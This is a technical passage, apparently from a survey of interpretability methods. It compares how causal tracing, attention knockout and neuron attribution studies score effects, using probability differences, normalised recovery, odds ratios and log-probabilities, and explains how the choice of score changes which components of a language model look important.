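In a hypothetical example, the answer has a probability of 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.15 after a researcher restores the state at layer 5, a gain of 0.10. If restoring the same state with the MLP layers frozen raises the probability to only 0.06, then 0.09 of that gain depended on those layers' response to the restored state.

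When Meng and colleagues froze the MLP layers, clean states at the lowest layers lost their effect, while states at higher layers kept most of theirs. The MLP layers seem to have already added the information needed for the answer by that depth. Freezing attention instead produced no such contrast between low and high layers.

The freezing test adds to the evidence from the peak of 6.6 points, which could partly reflect information that the clean MLP outputs had taken over from earlier components. It shows that the response of the MLP layers after the restored state matters, because an early clean state has little effect without it. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token.

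Because the test freezes many MLP layers together, it can't isolate the effect of any one layer. Each frozen layer also keeps adding its corrupted output, which may push the model towards a wrong answer, so part of the lost effect could come from that interference. The result concerns the path information takes when the model answers, and doesn't establish whether the same layers are the best place to edit a fact.

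### Which facts make up the average

A model can give the right answer without recalling anything about the subject. It may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has memorised where Lindgren was born, or because the name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) sorted completions by GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models into four groups and traced each group separately.

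| Group | How they selected it | Example from GPT-2 XL | Where restoring has an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Correct and stable answer about a well-known subject, with no sign of a shortcut | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → Singapore | Clear peak in middle MLP layers at the last subject token; much smaller late effect |
| Heuristics | Stable answer about an invented subject, with one recognisable shortcut | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → Ukraine | No position stands out; the last subject token matters more than in generic text |
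| Guesswork | Answer of the right type that appears for only one phrasing | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → Russia (correct: Berlin) | Late layers at the last prompt token |
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentence that doesn't continue with a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → the | Late layers at the last prompt token; no notable MLP effect at the subject |

An answer counts as stable if it is among the model's top three for at least five phrasings of the question. A subject counts as well known if its Wikipedia page had more than 1,000 views in 2019. Page views are a proxy for how likely the model is to have memorised facts about the subject. The shortcuts are names that suggest a nationality, prompts that suggest an answer regardless of the subject, and answers that repeat part of the subject's name.

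Only exact recall shows the pattern that Meng and colleagues reported. This supports their interpretation, since the MLP peak appears when the model has something to recall and is missing from generic text. The traces also differ enough between groups that a small neural network, given only the indirect effects at three tokens, assigned 72 to 78 percent of new examples to the right group, depending on the model. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

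Saynova and colleagues then combined 330 examples of exact recall, 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork. Their average looks much like Meng and colleagues' result, with a peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, although two thirds of the examples come from groups without a clear peak there.

One reason could be that confident answers have more probability to lose and regain. To check this, Saynova and colleagues compared the plain difference with recovery normalised by the absolute size of the gap, with each value limited to between −1 and 1. Exact recall dominates the plain average, and normalising weakens the peak at the last subject token but doesn't remove it.

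A constructed example shows why both can be true. Suppose that noise lowers the probability of the answer by 0.50 in exact recall, 0.10 in heuristics and 0.05 in guesswork, and that restoring a middle MLP layer recovers 60, 10 and 10 percent of these losses. The gains are then 0.30, 0.01 and 0.005. If the groups are equal in size, exact recall accounts for 95 percent of the plain average. It still accounts for 75 percent of the normalised average, because it is the only group with a large recovery. Normalising removes the extra weight of confident answers, but a single average can't describe groups that behave differently.

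Confidence and type of recall are also hard to separate in these data. For their main results, Saynova and colleagues used the examples with the highest probabilities in each group. When they traced a mixture of low-probability examples instead, the last prompt token had larger effects. They acknowledge that this may be because their test for confident answers is imperfect, or because models process likely and unlikely answers differently. Some of the difference between their groups could therefore reflect the model's confidence rather than the type of recall.

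Among 1,209 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, Saynova and colleagues found 510 that the model could have answered with a shortcut and about 478 that probably require exact recall. They couldn't test for guesswork, because the dataset has just one phrasing per fact. Some prompts almost give the answer away, such as one that ends in "plays the sport of ice", to which the answer is "hockey". Eight prompts contain the word "not", which makes the sentence false when it is completed with the supposedly correct answer. Both problems can arise because the model wrote part of the prompt.

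The total effect helps to find such cases. Adding noise to the subject raised the probability of the answer for 22 of the facts and lowered it by less than 40 percent for another 37. Many of these prompts suggest the answer even without the subject. They have little influence on an average of plain differences, because there is almost no lost probability to restore, but they count as much as any other prompt in a normalised average.

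### A reproduction with a late MLP effect

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, repeated the averaged tracing with Meng and colleagues' settings. They too found MLP effects at the subject and attention effects at the end of the prompt. They also found a weaker MLP effect at the end, which matches individual traces where MLP layers matter in both places. They conclude that the division between the roles of MLP and attention layers is less stable than Meng and colleagues assumed.

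The late MLP effect fits Saynova and colleagues' results, which show late effects at the last token for guesses and generic text. A prompt set would produce both peaks if the model guesses on some prompts. This doesn't prove that guesses caused the late effect in the reproduction, since nobody sorted those prompts by type.

Niu, Liu and colleagues also applied causal tracing to two grammar tasks, in which the model has to match a noun with "this" or "these", or a verb with its subject. The separation between early MLP layers and late attention disappeared in the first task and was less clear in the second, where the MLP effect peaked at layers 30 to 35 and attention peaked earlier, at about layer 25. They present this as evidence against a fixed two-step process for language in general. It is weaker evidence against Meng and colleagues' narrower claim about facts, because choosing between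 "is" and "are" doesn't require a memorised fact about a named subject. If grammar had produced the same early MLP peak, there would be more reason to doubt that the peak is related to recalling facts.

### Tracing newer models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applied the plain difference to 17 models, using 100 correctly answered CounterFact prompts. In GPT and Llama models, early MLP layers had large effects at the last subject token. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models derived from Qwen, early attention layers had larger effects. Meng and colleagues had already seen some sign of this in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, where attention in the first layers was more prominent than in GPT-2.

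The freezing test gave a different result for the Qwen-based models. Their early attention layers had high scores, but freezing them hardly reduced the average indirect effect. Choe and colleagues think this is because the test doesn't suppress attention enough, so they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. The results again suggested that attention was important. But because they changed both the intervention and the score, the experiment can't show which change resolved the disagreement. It is also possible that restoring and freezing measure different things, as when one part of a network can stand in for another.

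*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found a milder version of the same pattern in a larger Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. MLP layers remained the main early site, and attention made a secondary contribution. The study used normalised recovery, but the score alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the models and prompts also differ. The study mainly compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps. The diffusion models had weaker peaks. Lower confidence could have been the cause, because tracing tends to give sharper results for confident answers. The researchers therefore compared facts with similar clean probabilities, and the diffusion models' peaks were weaker in every range. Normalising each fact by its gap wouldn't have been enough to rule out lower confidence as the cause.

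Normalised scores can be hard to interpret when they exceed 1. *Moir* (2026), a paper on knowledge editing, traced base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1 and OLMo2 on 100 CounterFact prompts. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, the average recovery reached 1.11 at layer 14. Restoring that layer may have made the model more confident than it was on the clean prompt, or a few prompts with small gaps between the clean and corrupted runs may have pulled the average up. The paper describes Qwen3-8B as having the sharpest concentration of facts among these models, but the average alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

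Other studies keep closer to the original method. *PRISM Edit* (2026) used the plain difference to trace 500 facts that depend on a date in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the averaged traces and the freezing test on Gemma-2-2B, and edited layers 3 to 10, where the results of freezing MLP layers and freezing attention differed most. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) traced six sizes of Qwen2.5. At every size, tokens in the question had effects mainly in the early and middle layers, while tokens after the question had effects mostly in the last third of the model.

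Causal tracing can also measure effects on outputs other than the answer. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the components that produce an answer also determine how certain the model is. They studied eight Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they used 32 attempts at each question to train a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the last layer how likely the model is to answer correctly.

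Teplica and colleagues rewrote 100 CounterFact prompts as questions, replaced the subject's embeddings with zeros, and restored activations one location at a time. For every restored run, they recorded the probability of the answer's first token and the probe's output. Both range from 0 to 1, but corruption can lower one much more than the other. The researchers therefore converted both into normalised recovery and predicted that the two recovery values would be equal. If a restored state brings the answer halfway back to its clean probability, the probe should also return halfway to its clean output.

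On most questions, this prediction explained more than 60 percent of the variation in the answer's probability across locations. The analysis excluded questions on which the clean probability was 5 percent or less, since there was hardly anything to predict. The probe's confidence usually recovered or fell more than the answer's probability did. When the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring the word "Google" made the correct answer, also "Google", less likely than in the corrupted run but raised the probe's confidence. A score based only on the answer would count the component as harmful and miss that it increased certainty.

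The choice of scale may also explain part of the imperfect match. Recovery in probability and recovery in log-odds can differ widely for the same patch, so a relation that is curved on one scale may be straighter on another. Teplica and colleagues' result shows that the two outputs respond to largely the same locations, but it gives less evidence about whether they respond in equal proportion.

| Study | Models | Score |
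|---|---|---|
| Choe and colleagues | 17 GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models | Probability difference |
| *PRISM Edit* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Probability difference |
| Teplica and colleagues | Eight Llama and Gemma models | Normalised recovery |
| *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* | Ordinary and diffusion models in matched pairs | Normalised recovery |
| *Moir* | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1 and OLMo2 | Normalised recovery |

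Normalising makes sense when a study compares effect sizes between models or between different outputs. Choe and colleagues did not need it for their main finding because they compared attention with MLP layers within each model. The heights of their peaks are harder to compare between models.

### The case for the plain difference

The plain difference works well for this kind of experiment because it always lies between -1 and 1, so a single fact among 1,000 can shift the average by at most 0.1 percentage points. It also needs no denominator or chosen wrong answer, which suits Gaussian noise.

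The gain in probability is easy to interpret as a number of correct answers. If a researcher sampled one token from the model's probabilities for each of Meng and colleagues' 1,000 prompts, about 270 would be correct in the clean run and 85 in the corrupted run. Restoring the best hidden state at the subject would add about 87 correct answers. Readers who are told instead that a component doubles the answer's probability, or adds 0.69 nats to its log probability, also need the starting probability to work out how many more answers would be correct.

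The difference in probability is also small for changes that hardly affect the output. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.001 adds about one correct answer per thousand samples, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 adds 100. The difference is about 100 times larger for the second rise, but the change in log-probability is about ten times larger for the first.

Whether this is an advantage depends on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher looking for the components behind the answers a model actually gives may well want confident answers to count for more, but one looking for traces of facts the model barely knows will miss much of the relevant evidence. In either case, reporting the clean and corrupted averages alongside the indirect effect, as Meng and colleagues did, lets readers calculate the indirect effect's share of the total effect.

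## Likelihood ratios and percentage changes: gender bias, arithmetic and attention knockout

A relative score gives more weight to facts the model barely knows than a plain difference does. Researchers have used relative scores to study gender bias, arithmetic and the attention that carries a fact to the end of a prompt. These scores don't all divide by the same quantity, and the choice of divisor affects which results look large.

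### The odds of "he" against "she"

Vig and colleagues wanted to know which neurons and attention heads lead GPT-2 to associate professions with a gender. On the prompt "The nurse said that", they divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she" to get the pairwise odds. They then replaced "nurse" with "man" and computed the odds again.

| Prompt | P(he) | P(she) | Odds of "he" against "she" |
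|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect is the proportional change in the odds:

total effect = odds after / odds before − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

(Using the four probabilities without first rounding the odds gives 93.8.) For the indirect effect, the prompt still contains "nurse", but one component takes the value it has on "The man said that". The formula stays the same, with the odds from the patched run in the numerator. An effect of 0 means the odds didn't change. The lowest possible value is −1, and there is no upper limit.

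This score is closely related to the logit difference. The pairwise odds are the exponential of the logit difference, so dividing one set of odds by another subtracts the exponents:

effect + 1 = odds after / odds before = exp(logit difference after − logit difference before)

In the example, the logit difference between "he" and "she" rises by 4.55, from −1.98 to 2.57. exp(4.55) is about 95, which is the unrounded effect plus one.

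On a single prompt, the two scores therefore rank components in the same order. Over several prompts the rankings can differ, because Vig and colleagues take the exponential before averaging. Suppose one component raises the logit difference by 1 on each of two prompts, and another raises it by 1.9 on one prompt and leaves it unchanged on the other. The first has the larger mean change in logit difference (1 against 0.95), but the second has the larger mean effect (2.84 against 1.72).

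Vig and colleagues chose a proportional change because the odds vary so much between prompts. With "man" in their 17 sentence templates, the odds of "he" against "she" ranged from 3.0 to 55.4. If a component doubled the odds, the difference would be 3.0 in one template and 55.4 in another, but the proportional change would be 1 in both.

The templates and 169 professions make 2,873 prompts. The average total effect on them ranges from 97 to 225 across five sizes of GPT-2, compared with 0.12 for a small GPT-2 with random weights. On Winobias, a dataset of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, the total effects are 0.12 to 1.05. One of its prompts is about a nurse who examines a farmer "because she", and the possible continuations are "was caring" and "was screaming". Changing "she" to "he" should make "was screaming" more likely.

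Vig and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes between these datasets because the tasks differ so much. The formula also differs slightly, since they use the geometric mean of the token probabilities for continuations of several words. With two tokens, this is the square root of the product of the probabilities, so a hundredfold change in the odds of the whole continuation becomes a tenfold change in the score.

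They also repeated their analyses with three other scores. All three first rescale the probabilities of the two continuations so that they add up to 1. The normalised difference subtracts one from the other and compares the result before and after the intervention. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in the two probabilities. The largest log ratio is the logarithm of the bigger factor by which either probability changes, in whichever direction. These are the total effects on Winobias:

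| Model | Change in odds | Largest log ratio | Normalised difference | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distilled | 0.118 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.358 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.249 | 0.183 | 0.079 | 0.405 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.774 | 0.409 | 0.164 | 0.438 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.751 | 0.383 | 0.166 | 0.425 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.049 | 0.446 | 0.205 | 0.456 |

The models rank in nearly the same order under all four scores (medium and large swap places under the normalised difference). But the effect in GPT-2 XL is almost nine times that in the distilled model by the change in odds, and only about 1.3 times by total variation. The attention heads that stand out are also broadly the same under all four scores, though the gap between them and the other heads is smaller under the alternatives. The choice of score therefore has little effect on the conclusion that a few heads in the middle layers carry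 most of the effect, but it greatly changes estimates of how much more biased one model is than another.

### Why relative effects don't add up

In GPT-2 small, changing all neurons together has an effect of 112.3 on the profession prompts, while the effects of changing them one at a time add up to 4.0. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another. They also conclude that attention heads work mostly independently, because on Winobias the sum of the heads' individual effects differs from their joint effect by at most 11.3 percent.

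Part of this contrast could come from how the score is calculated. If ten components each multiply the odds by 1.5, their separate effects are 0.5 each and sum to 5. Together they multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 57.7, so their joint effect is 56.7, even though each adds the same amount to the logit difference as it does alone. If each component multiplied the odds by only 1.02, the sum would be 0.20 and the joint effect 0.22. Small percentage changes are nearly additive, and the effects on Winobias are small. Comparing logarithms would show whether the neurons amplify one another beyond this compounding.

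Later studies applied the score to grammar. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) measures how much a model's preference for the right verb form depends on individual neurons, and *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) does the same for models of several languages. The 2022 paper divides the probability of the wrong form by the probability of the right one, so a patch that disturbs a useful neuron raises the ratio.

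### Two relative changes for arithmetic and facts

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, looked for the components that work out answers to questions such as "How much is 12 plus 5?". They save an activation from this prompt and patch it into a run on another, such as "How much is 20 plus 3?". If the component carries information about the result, 17 should become more likely and 23 less likely. With P for probabilities before the patch and P* for those after it, the indirect effect is

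effect = ½ × [ (P*(17) − P(17)) / P(17) + (P(23) − P*(23)) / P*(23) ]

The first term is the relative gain of 17. The second measures the loss of 23, but divides it by the probability after the patch instead of the one before. Each term is therefore a factor minus one, and the formula simplifies to

effect = ½ × (factor by which 17 rises + factor by which 23 falls) − 1

Stolfo and colleagues use two terms to measure how far a component shifts probability from one result to the other. A score for 17 alone would miss a component that mainly suppresses 23. The unusual denominator puts the two terms on the same scale. An ordinary relative loss can't exceed 1, so a large gain for 17 would outweigh it.

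Both denominators can become tiny. P(17) is small from the start if the model is good at arithmetic, because 17 is a wrong answer to 20 plus 3. P*(23) becomes small when a patch works well, and also when a patch simply damages the model's output. Three constructed patches show what this does to the score:

| | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(17) | 0.002 to 0.10 | 0.002 to 0.02 | stays at 0.002 |
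| P(23) | 0.60 to 0.30 | 0.60 to 0.06 | 0.60 to 0.0006 |
| Average of the two relative changes | 25 | 9 | 499.5 |
| Proportional change in odds | 99 | 99 | 999 |
| Change in logit difference | 4.61 | 4.61 | 6.91 |

Stolfo and colleagues' score averages two factors, while the proportional change in odds multiplies them. Patches A and B change the odds equally, but A's average is almost three times as high because one of its factors is large. Patch C ranks first by every score even though it doesn't raise the probability of 17, so a high average doesn't guarantee that the model moved towards the new answer.

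The main experiments used the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, with 50 pairs of prompts for each of six phrasings of each arithmetic operation. Attention in layers 11 to 18 and MLPs around layer 20 had large effects at the last token. Stolfo and colleagues then chose pairs with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 plus 7 and 14 plus 18. The attention effects hardly changed, but the MLP effects dropped sharply. This suggests that attention brings the numbers to the last token and the MLPs there add information about the result.

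(When both prompts have the same answer, the score can't be negative. A patch that doubles the answer's probability and one that halves it both score 0.25, so it measures disturbance in either direction.)

To compare arithmetic with other tasks, they calculated how much of the effect comes from MLP layers in the second half of the model at the last token:

relative importance = sum of ln(effect + 1) over these late MLP layers / the same sum over all MLP layers and tokens

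The factual task uses six relations from LAMA, a benchmark of facts, with 100 pairs of subjects for each. The prompts in a pair differ only in the subject. For example, "Paris is the capital of" is paired with the same prompt about another capital. In a third task, the model must give a number that the prompt already contains, such as how many of a certain item Paul has.

| Task in GPT-J | Relative importance of late MLP layers at the last token |
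|---|---|
| Arithmetic, different results | 40.2% |
| Arithmetic, same result | 4.4% |
| Finding a number in the prompt | 8.7% |
| Recalling a fact | 4.2% |

On factual prompts, the strongest MLP effects were in early layers at the subject, which agrees with causal tracing. Three other models showed the same drop in arithmetic when the result stayed fixed, for example from 43.2 to 5.8 percent in Pythia 2.8B. Among the 400 neurons with the largest effects in layer 19, 9 to 10 percent were the same for arithmetic and facts, no more than expected by chance.

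Using shares was sensible because the raw effects depend on how well the model does the task. Stolfo and colleagues saw larger effects for operations that GPT-J answers more accurately, and its accuracy was 82.8 percent for multiplication but 40.8 percent for division. A share compares components within one task, so overall differences in effect size between tasks matter less. The logarithm in the formula also keeps one very large effect from dominating. With it, two components with effects of 99 and 9 contribute 67 and 33 percent of the total, instead of 92 and 8 percent.

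Late MLP layers may still matter for recalling facts, despite their low share. Like other experiments that only replace the subject, this one would miss a layer that makes all country names more likely. Stolfo and colleagues repeated the arithmetic analysis with differences in log-probability and found the same important locations. They report this check only for GPT-J on questions with two numbers, so it supports the arithmetic result more directly than the comparison with facts.

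Stolfo, Jin and colleagues used almost the same formula earlier, in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (2022). They call it the "relative change in confidence" and credit the 2021 grammar study as their inspiration. They change the numbers or wording of a maths problem instead of a component inside the model.

### Blocking attention while a model recalls a fact

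In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used a relative score to find out when information about the subject reaches the end of the prompt. Their method, attention knockout, doesn't need a second prompt. For "Beats Music is owned by", for instance, they stopped the last token from attending to "Beats Music" in certain layers and measured the relative change in the probability of "Apple".

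Attention heads turn raw scores into weights with a softmax. Geva and colleagues set the raw score for each blocked connection to minus infinity. Its exponential is zero, so the last token receives nothing from the blocked position in that layer, and the remaining weights still add up to 1. They do this for every head and for several neighbouring layers, because if they blocked only one layer, the information could still pass in the next one.

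| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 28 |
| Layers blocked together | 9 | 5 |
| CounterFact prompts | 1,209 | 1,199 |

The models answered all of these prompts correctly. Blocking the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues conclude that the last token first takes in the relation and later extracts the answer from the subject.

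These are relative losses, so a 60 percent drop takes an answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.20 or from 0.10 to 0.04. The paper gives no formula, so it is unclear whether it averages the percentage losses or calculates the percentage loss in the average probability. For example, if one answer falls from 0.80 to 0.40 and another from 0.05 to 0.045, the mean of the two percentage losses is 30 percent, but the mean probability falls by 48 percent because the answer with the higher initial probability has more weight.

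Part of the 60 percent drop occurs because blocking attention to a prompt's first token usually lowers the answer's probability a lot in GPT models, whatever the token is, and many prompts begin with the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40 percent. In GPT-J, blocking attention to the other words in layers 5 to 20 lowered the probability by about 20 percent when the first token was blocked and by less than 5 percent when it wasn't. The two peaks remained in both models, so the order of events is more certain than the size of the drops.

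Geva and colleagues also tried blocking windows of 1 to 21 layers, and larger windows caused larger drops. With a one-layer window in GPT-2 XL, blocking the relation words made no noticeable difference. A percentage from attention knockout therefore applies only to the particular layers and tokens that were blocked.

Other experiments support the role of the subject. When the last token could attend to no part of the subject except its final token, the model usually still made the same prediction. When the final subject token was also blocked, the probability typically fell by 50 to 100 percent. Geva and colleagues also counted how often the output of an attention layer at the last token, translated directly into a vocabulary token, was already the model's answer. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2 percent of prompts in GPT-2 XL, but for only 30.2 percent when they blocked attention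 to the subject. This count doesn't depend on the starting probability, so the use of percentage changes doesn't fully explain the effect.

Causal tracing shows which activations can restore the answer, while attention knockout shows the layers at which the last token needs access to another position. The largest knockout effect may therefore come many layers after the largest tracing effect at the subject without contradicting it.

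### Losses stop at 100 percent

Geva and colleagues start from a high probability and measure how much of it disappears, while a restoring experiment starts from a low probability and measures how much comes back. The percentage change has very different limits in the two cases.

| Starting probability | Largest possible loss | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −100% | +67% |
| 0.01 | −100% | +9,900% |
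| 0.000001 | −100% | +99,999,900% |

In Meng and colleagues' tracing experiment, the noise lowered the average probability by 69 percent in relative terms, but a full recovery would raise it by 219 percent. A 60 percent drop from a knockout and a 150 percent gain from restoring both change the probability by a factor of 2.5, though a reader comparing the percentages might think the gain is much larger.

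The same thing happens with odds. In the nurse example, the odds of "he" against "she" rise by about 9,400 percent. The effect is a gain because Vig and colleagues chose to put the less likely pronoun in the numerator. If they had divided the probability of "she" by that of "he", the same experiment would have given a loss of 98.9 percent.

Large losses are hard to tell apart when measured as percentage changes. If one knockout lowers an answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.006 and another lowers it to 0.00006, the losses are 99 and 99.99 percent, while the log-probability changes are −4.6 and −9.2. This hardly matters to a researcher who only wants to know whether the model can still give the answer, since it practically can't in either case. It matters more when comparing how strongly two components support the answer.

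Relative losses from confident answers are also much safer to average than relative gains from corrupted runs, because a loss can't exceed 100 percent, but one gain from a tiny starting probability can be large enough to dominate the mean.

### When a hundredfold rise means almost nothing

The main argument for relative scores is that they make facts with different starting probabilities comparable. If blocking attention to the subject halves the answer's probability on every prompt, the relative loss is 50 percent for each. An average of the absolute differences would instead be dominated by the prompts where the model started out most confident. Relative scores also help when comparing models, because a larger model may be more confident on the same prompts.

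But equal percentage changes in probability don't mean equal effects on the logits. Halving a probability of 0.90 lowers the log-odds against all other tokens by 2.40, while halving 0.02 lowers them by only 0.70. Relative scores are useful for comparing what share of the original probability remains after a knockout, but less useful for measuring what a component adds to the logits.

The more serious objection is that a ratio can be large even when both probabilities are tiny. A rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand is a hundredfold increase, and a rise from 0.20 to 0.80 is only fourfold, yet the first adds hardly any correct answers.

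Stolfo, Jin and colleagues' results on maths problems show that a large relative change in a model's confidence can have little effect on its answer. They compared the effect of new numbers that changed the correct result with the effect of new numbers that left it the same. By relative change in confidence, the first effect was 30 times as large as the second in GPT-J and 1,000 times as large in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters. However, the models changed their predictions almost as often when the result stayed the same as when it changed. The probabilities did shift, but the shift rarely decided which number the model ranked first.

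Taking logarithms reduces the problem. The hundredfold rise becomes 4.61 and the fourfold rise 1.39, so a fact with a hundredfold rise still ranks first but affects the average much less. Researchers have to take the logarithm for each fact before averaging, because taking the logarithm of the average doesn't remove the influence of one enormous ratio.

Another remedy is to set a minimum baseline, either by excluding prompts whose starting probability is below a threshold or by adding a small constant to both probabilities before dividing. With a constant of 0.001, the rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand counts as only 10 percent, while the rise from 0.20 to 0.80 still counts as almost 300 percent. But the constant is arbitrary, and results computed with different constants aren't comparable.

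In restoring experiments, the starting probability comes from the corrupted run, so a minimum threshold excludes the facts that the corruption erased most thoroughly. Stolfo and colleagues' two-term score uses the probability after the patch as one of its denominators. This probability isn't known before the experiment, and excluding small values afterwards would remove different prompts for different components.

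Geva and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by testing only facts the model gets right. The right answer is then the model's top prediction in the clean run, so the denominator is rarely tiny and the possible gains are modest. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), which extends attention knockout to Mamba-family models, uses 672 CounterFact facts that all the tested models answer correctly, so differences between models can't come from different prompts. The researchers found similar patterns when they gave each model its own set of correctly answered prompts.

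This filter works for breaking experiments because they divide by the clean probability. It doesn't protect restoring experiments, because the probability after corruption may be near zero even for a fact the model knows well. Saynova and colleagues found that correct answers can also come from guesses or shortcuts, so the filter selects correct predictions whether or not the model recalled the fact. Using only facts that every model answers correctly also leaves out those that only the stronger models know.

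Filtering examples by effect size is riskier. For Winobias, Vig and colleagues removed examples with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. In GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 examples and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The remaining examples are useful for finding the heads behind the bias because they have an effect to trace. But the higher average is partly a result of the selection, and each model keeps a different set of examples, so effect sizes are harder to compare between models.

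## Single neurons: probability increase against log-probability increase

Most of the experiments so far change whole layers, attention heads or hidden states. The 32 MLP layers of Llama-7B contain 352,256 neurons, and zeroing each one separately would take that many runs for a single prompt. Researchers therefore usually calculate a quick-to-compute score for every neuron and rerun the model only to check the neurons with the highest scores. Whether the score measures the increase in probability or in log-probability can affect which layers those neurons come from.

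### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express particular facts in BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in missing words. On a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored the MLP neurons at the position of the blank with a method called integrated gradients. It measures how steeply the answer's probability P rises as a neuron's activation w grows from zero to its actual value a:

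score = a × average of dP/dw over all activations from 0 to a

Multiplying the average slope by the distance gives the total rise, so the exact score of a single neuron is

score = P(answer, neuron at a) − P(answer, neuron at 0)

This is a probability difference from a breaking experiment that sets one activation to zero. Dai and colleagues approximate the average slope using 20 points between 0 and a.

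The first term is the same for every neuron on a prompt, because it comes from the unmodified run. Exact scores would therefore rank the neurons in the same order whether they used probability or log-probability. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) uses log-probability because brand names can have several tokens, whose log-probabilities can be summed.

Dai and colleagues look for the neurons for a fact by scoring neurons on an average of 8.63 phrasings of it. For each phrasing, they keep the neurons that score at least a fifth of the highest score. They then keep only the neurons that recur in most phrasings, because a neuron that responds to grammar or to a particular word should drop out when the wording changes. For comparison, they select neurons by activation alone and apply the same filters.

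| | Integrated gradients | Activation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability after zeroing them | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability after doubling them | +31.17% | −1.27% |

Most of the neurons Dai and colleagues found are in BERT's top layers. They found only about four per fact, partly because they adjusted the filter until the average was between two and five. The effect of changing these neurons is more informative than their number. Zeroing about four of them, out of 36,864 in the model, removes more than a quarter of the answer's probability, while zeroing the same number of highly active neurons hardly changes it.

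Because percentage losses and gains have different limits, the two effects are easier to compare as log-probability changes, which are −0.34 for zeroing and 0.27 for doubling. (Older summaries give larger effects. Synced (2021), a technology news site, reported a fall of 37.03 percent and a rise of 46.42 percent when the first preprint came out. The version that Dai and colleagues published in 2022 has the figures in the table.)

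### Shortcuts for the gradient

Dai and colleagues needed only 13.3 seconds per fact with nine prompts. Moving 36,864 neurons one at a time through 20 steps on each prompt would take 6.6 million gradient calculations, so their program almost certainly moves many neurons together. Each neuron's slope then depends on the values of the others, and its score no longer exactly equals the loss from zeroing it alone.

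Studies of larger models often use only the slope at the actual activation. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a neuron's causal effect as the same difference, P(neuron at a) − P(neuron at 0), and estimates it as a × dP/dw. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) does the same because the full method takes a lot of compute in models with 4 to 20 billion parameters.

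The shortcut of using only the slope at the neuron's actual activation can fail when the model is confident. In a constructed example, a neuron raises the answer's log-odds from 0 to 4, and so its probability from 0.50 to 0.98. Zeroing the neuron would lower the probability by 0.48. But the probability has almost stopped rising by the time the neuron reaches its actual activation, so the slope there gives an estimate of only 0.07. Averaging the slope over twenty steps from zero to the actual activation gives 0.46. Estimating the change in logit difference would avoid this particular problem, since the logits don't flatten out near certainty.

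In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored neurons by their effect on the logit difference in a grammar task. They compared integrated gradients with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear operations as linear around the given prompt and needs one backward pass instead of ten. RelP chose better sets of neurons in almost all settings. With about 200 neurons intact and the rest set to their average activations, Llama 3.1 8B kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb form. A method's results can therefore depend on how well it approximates an intervention's effect, as well as on the scale used to measure that effect.

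*One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) points out that a neuron with an activation of zero still carries information, so zero is as debatable a starting point here as it is in ablation.

### Two scores from a single run

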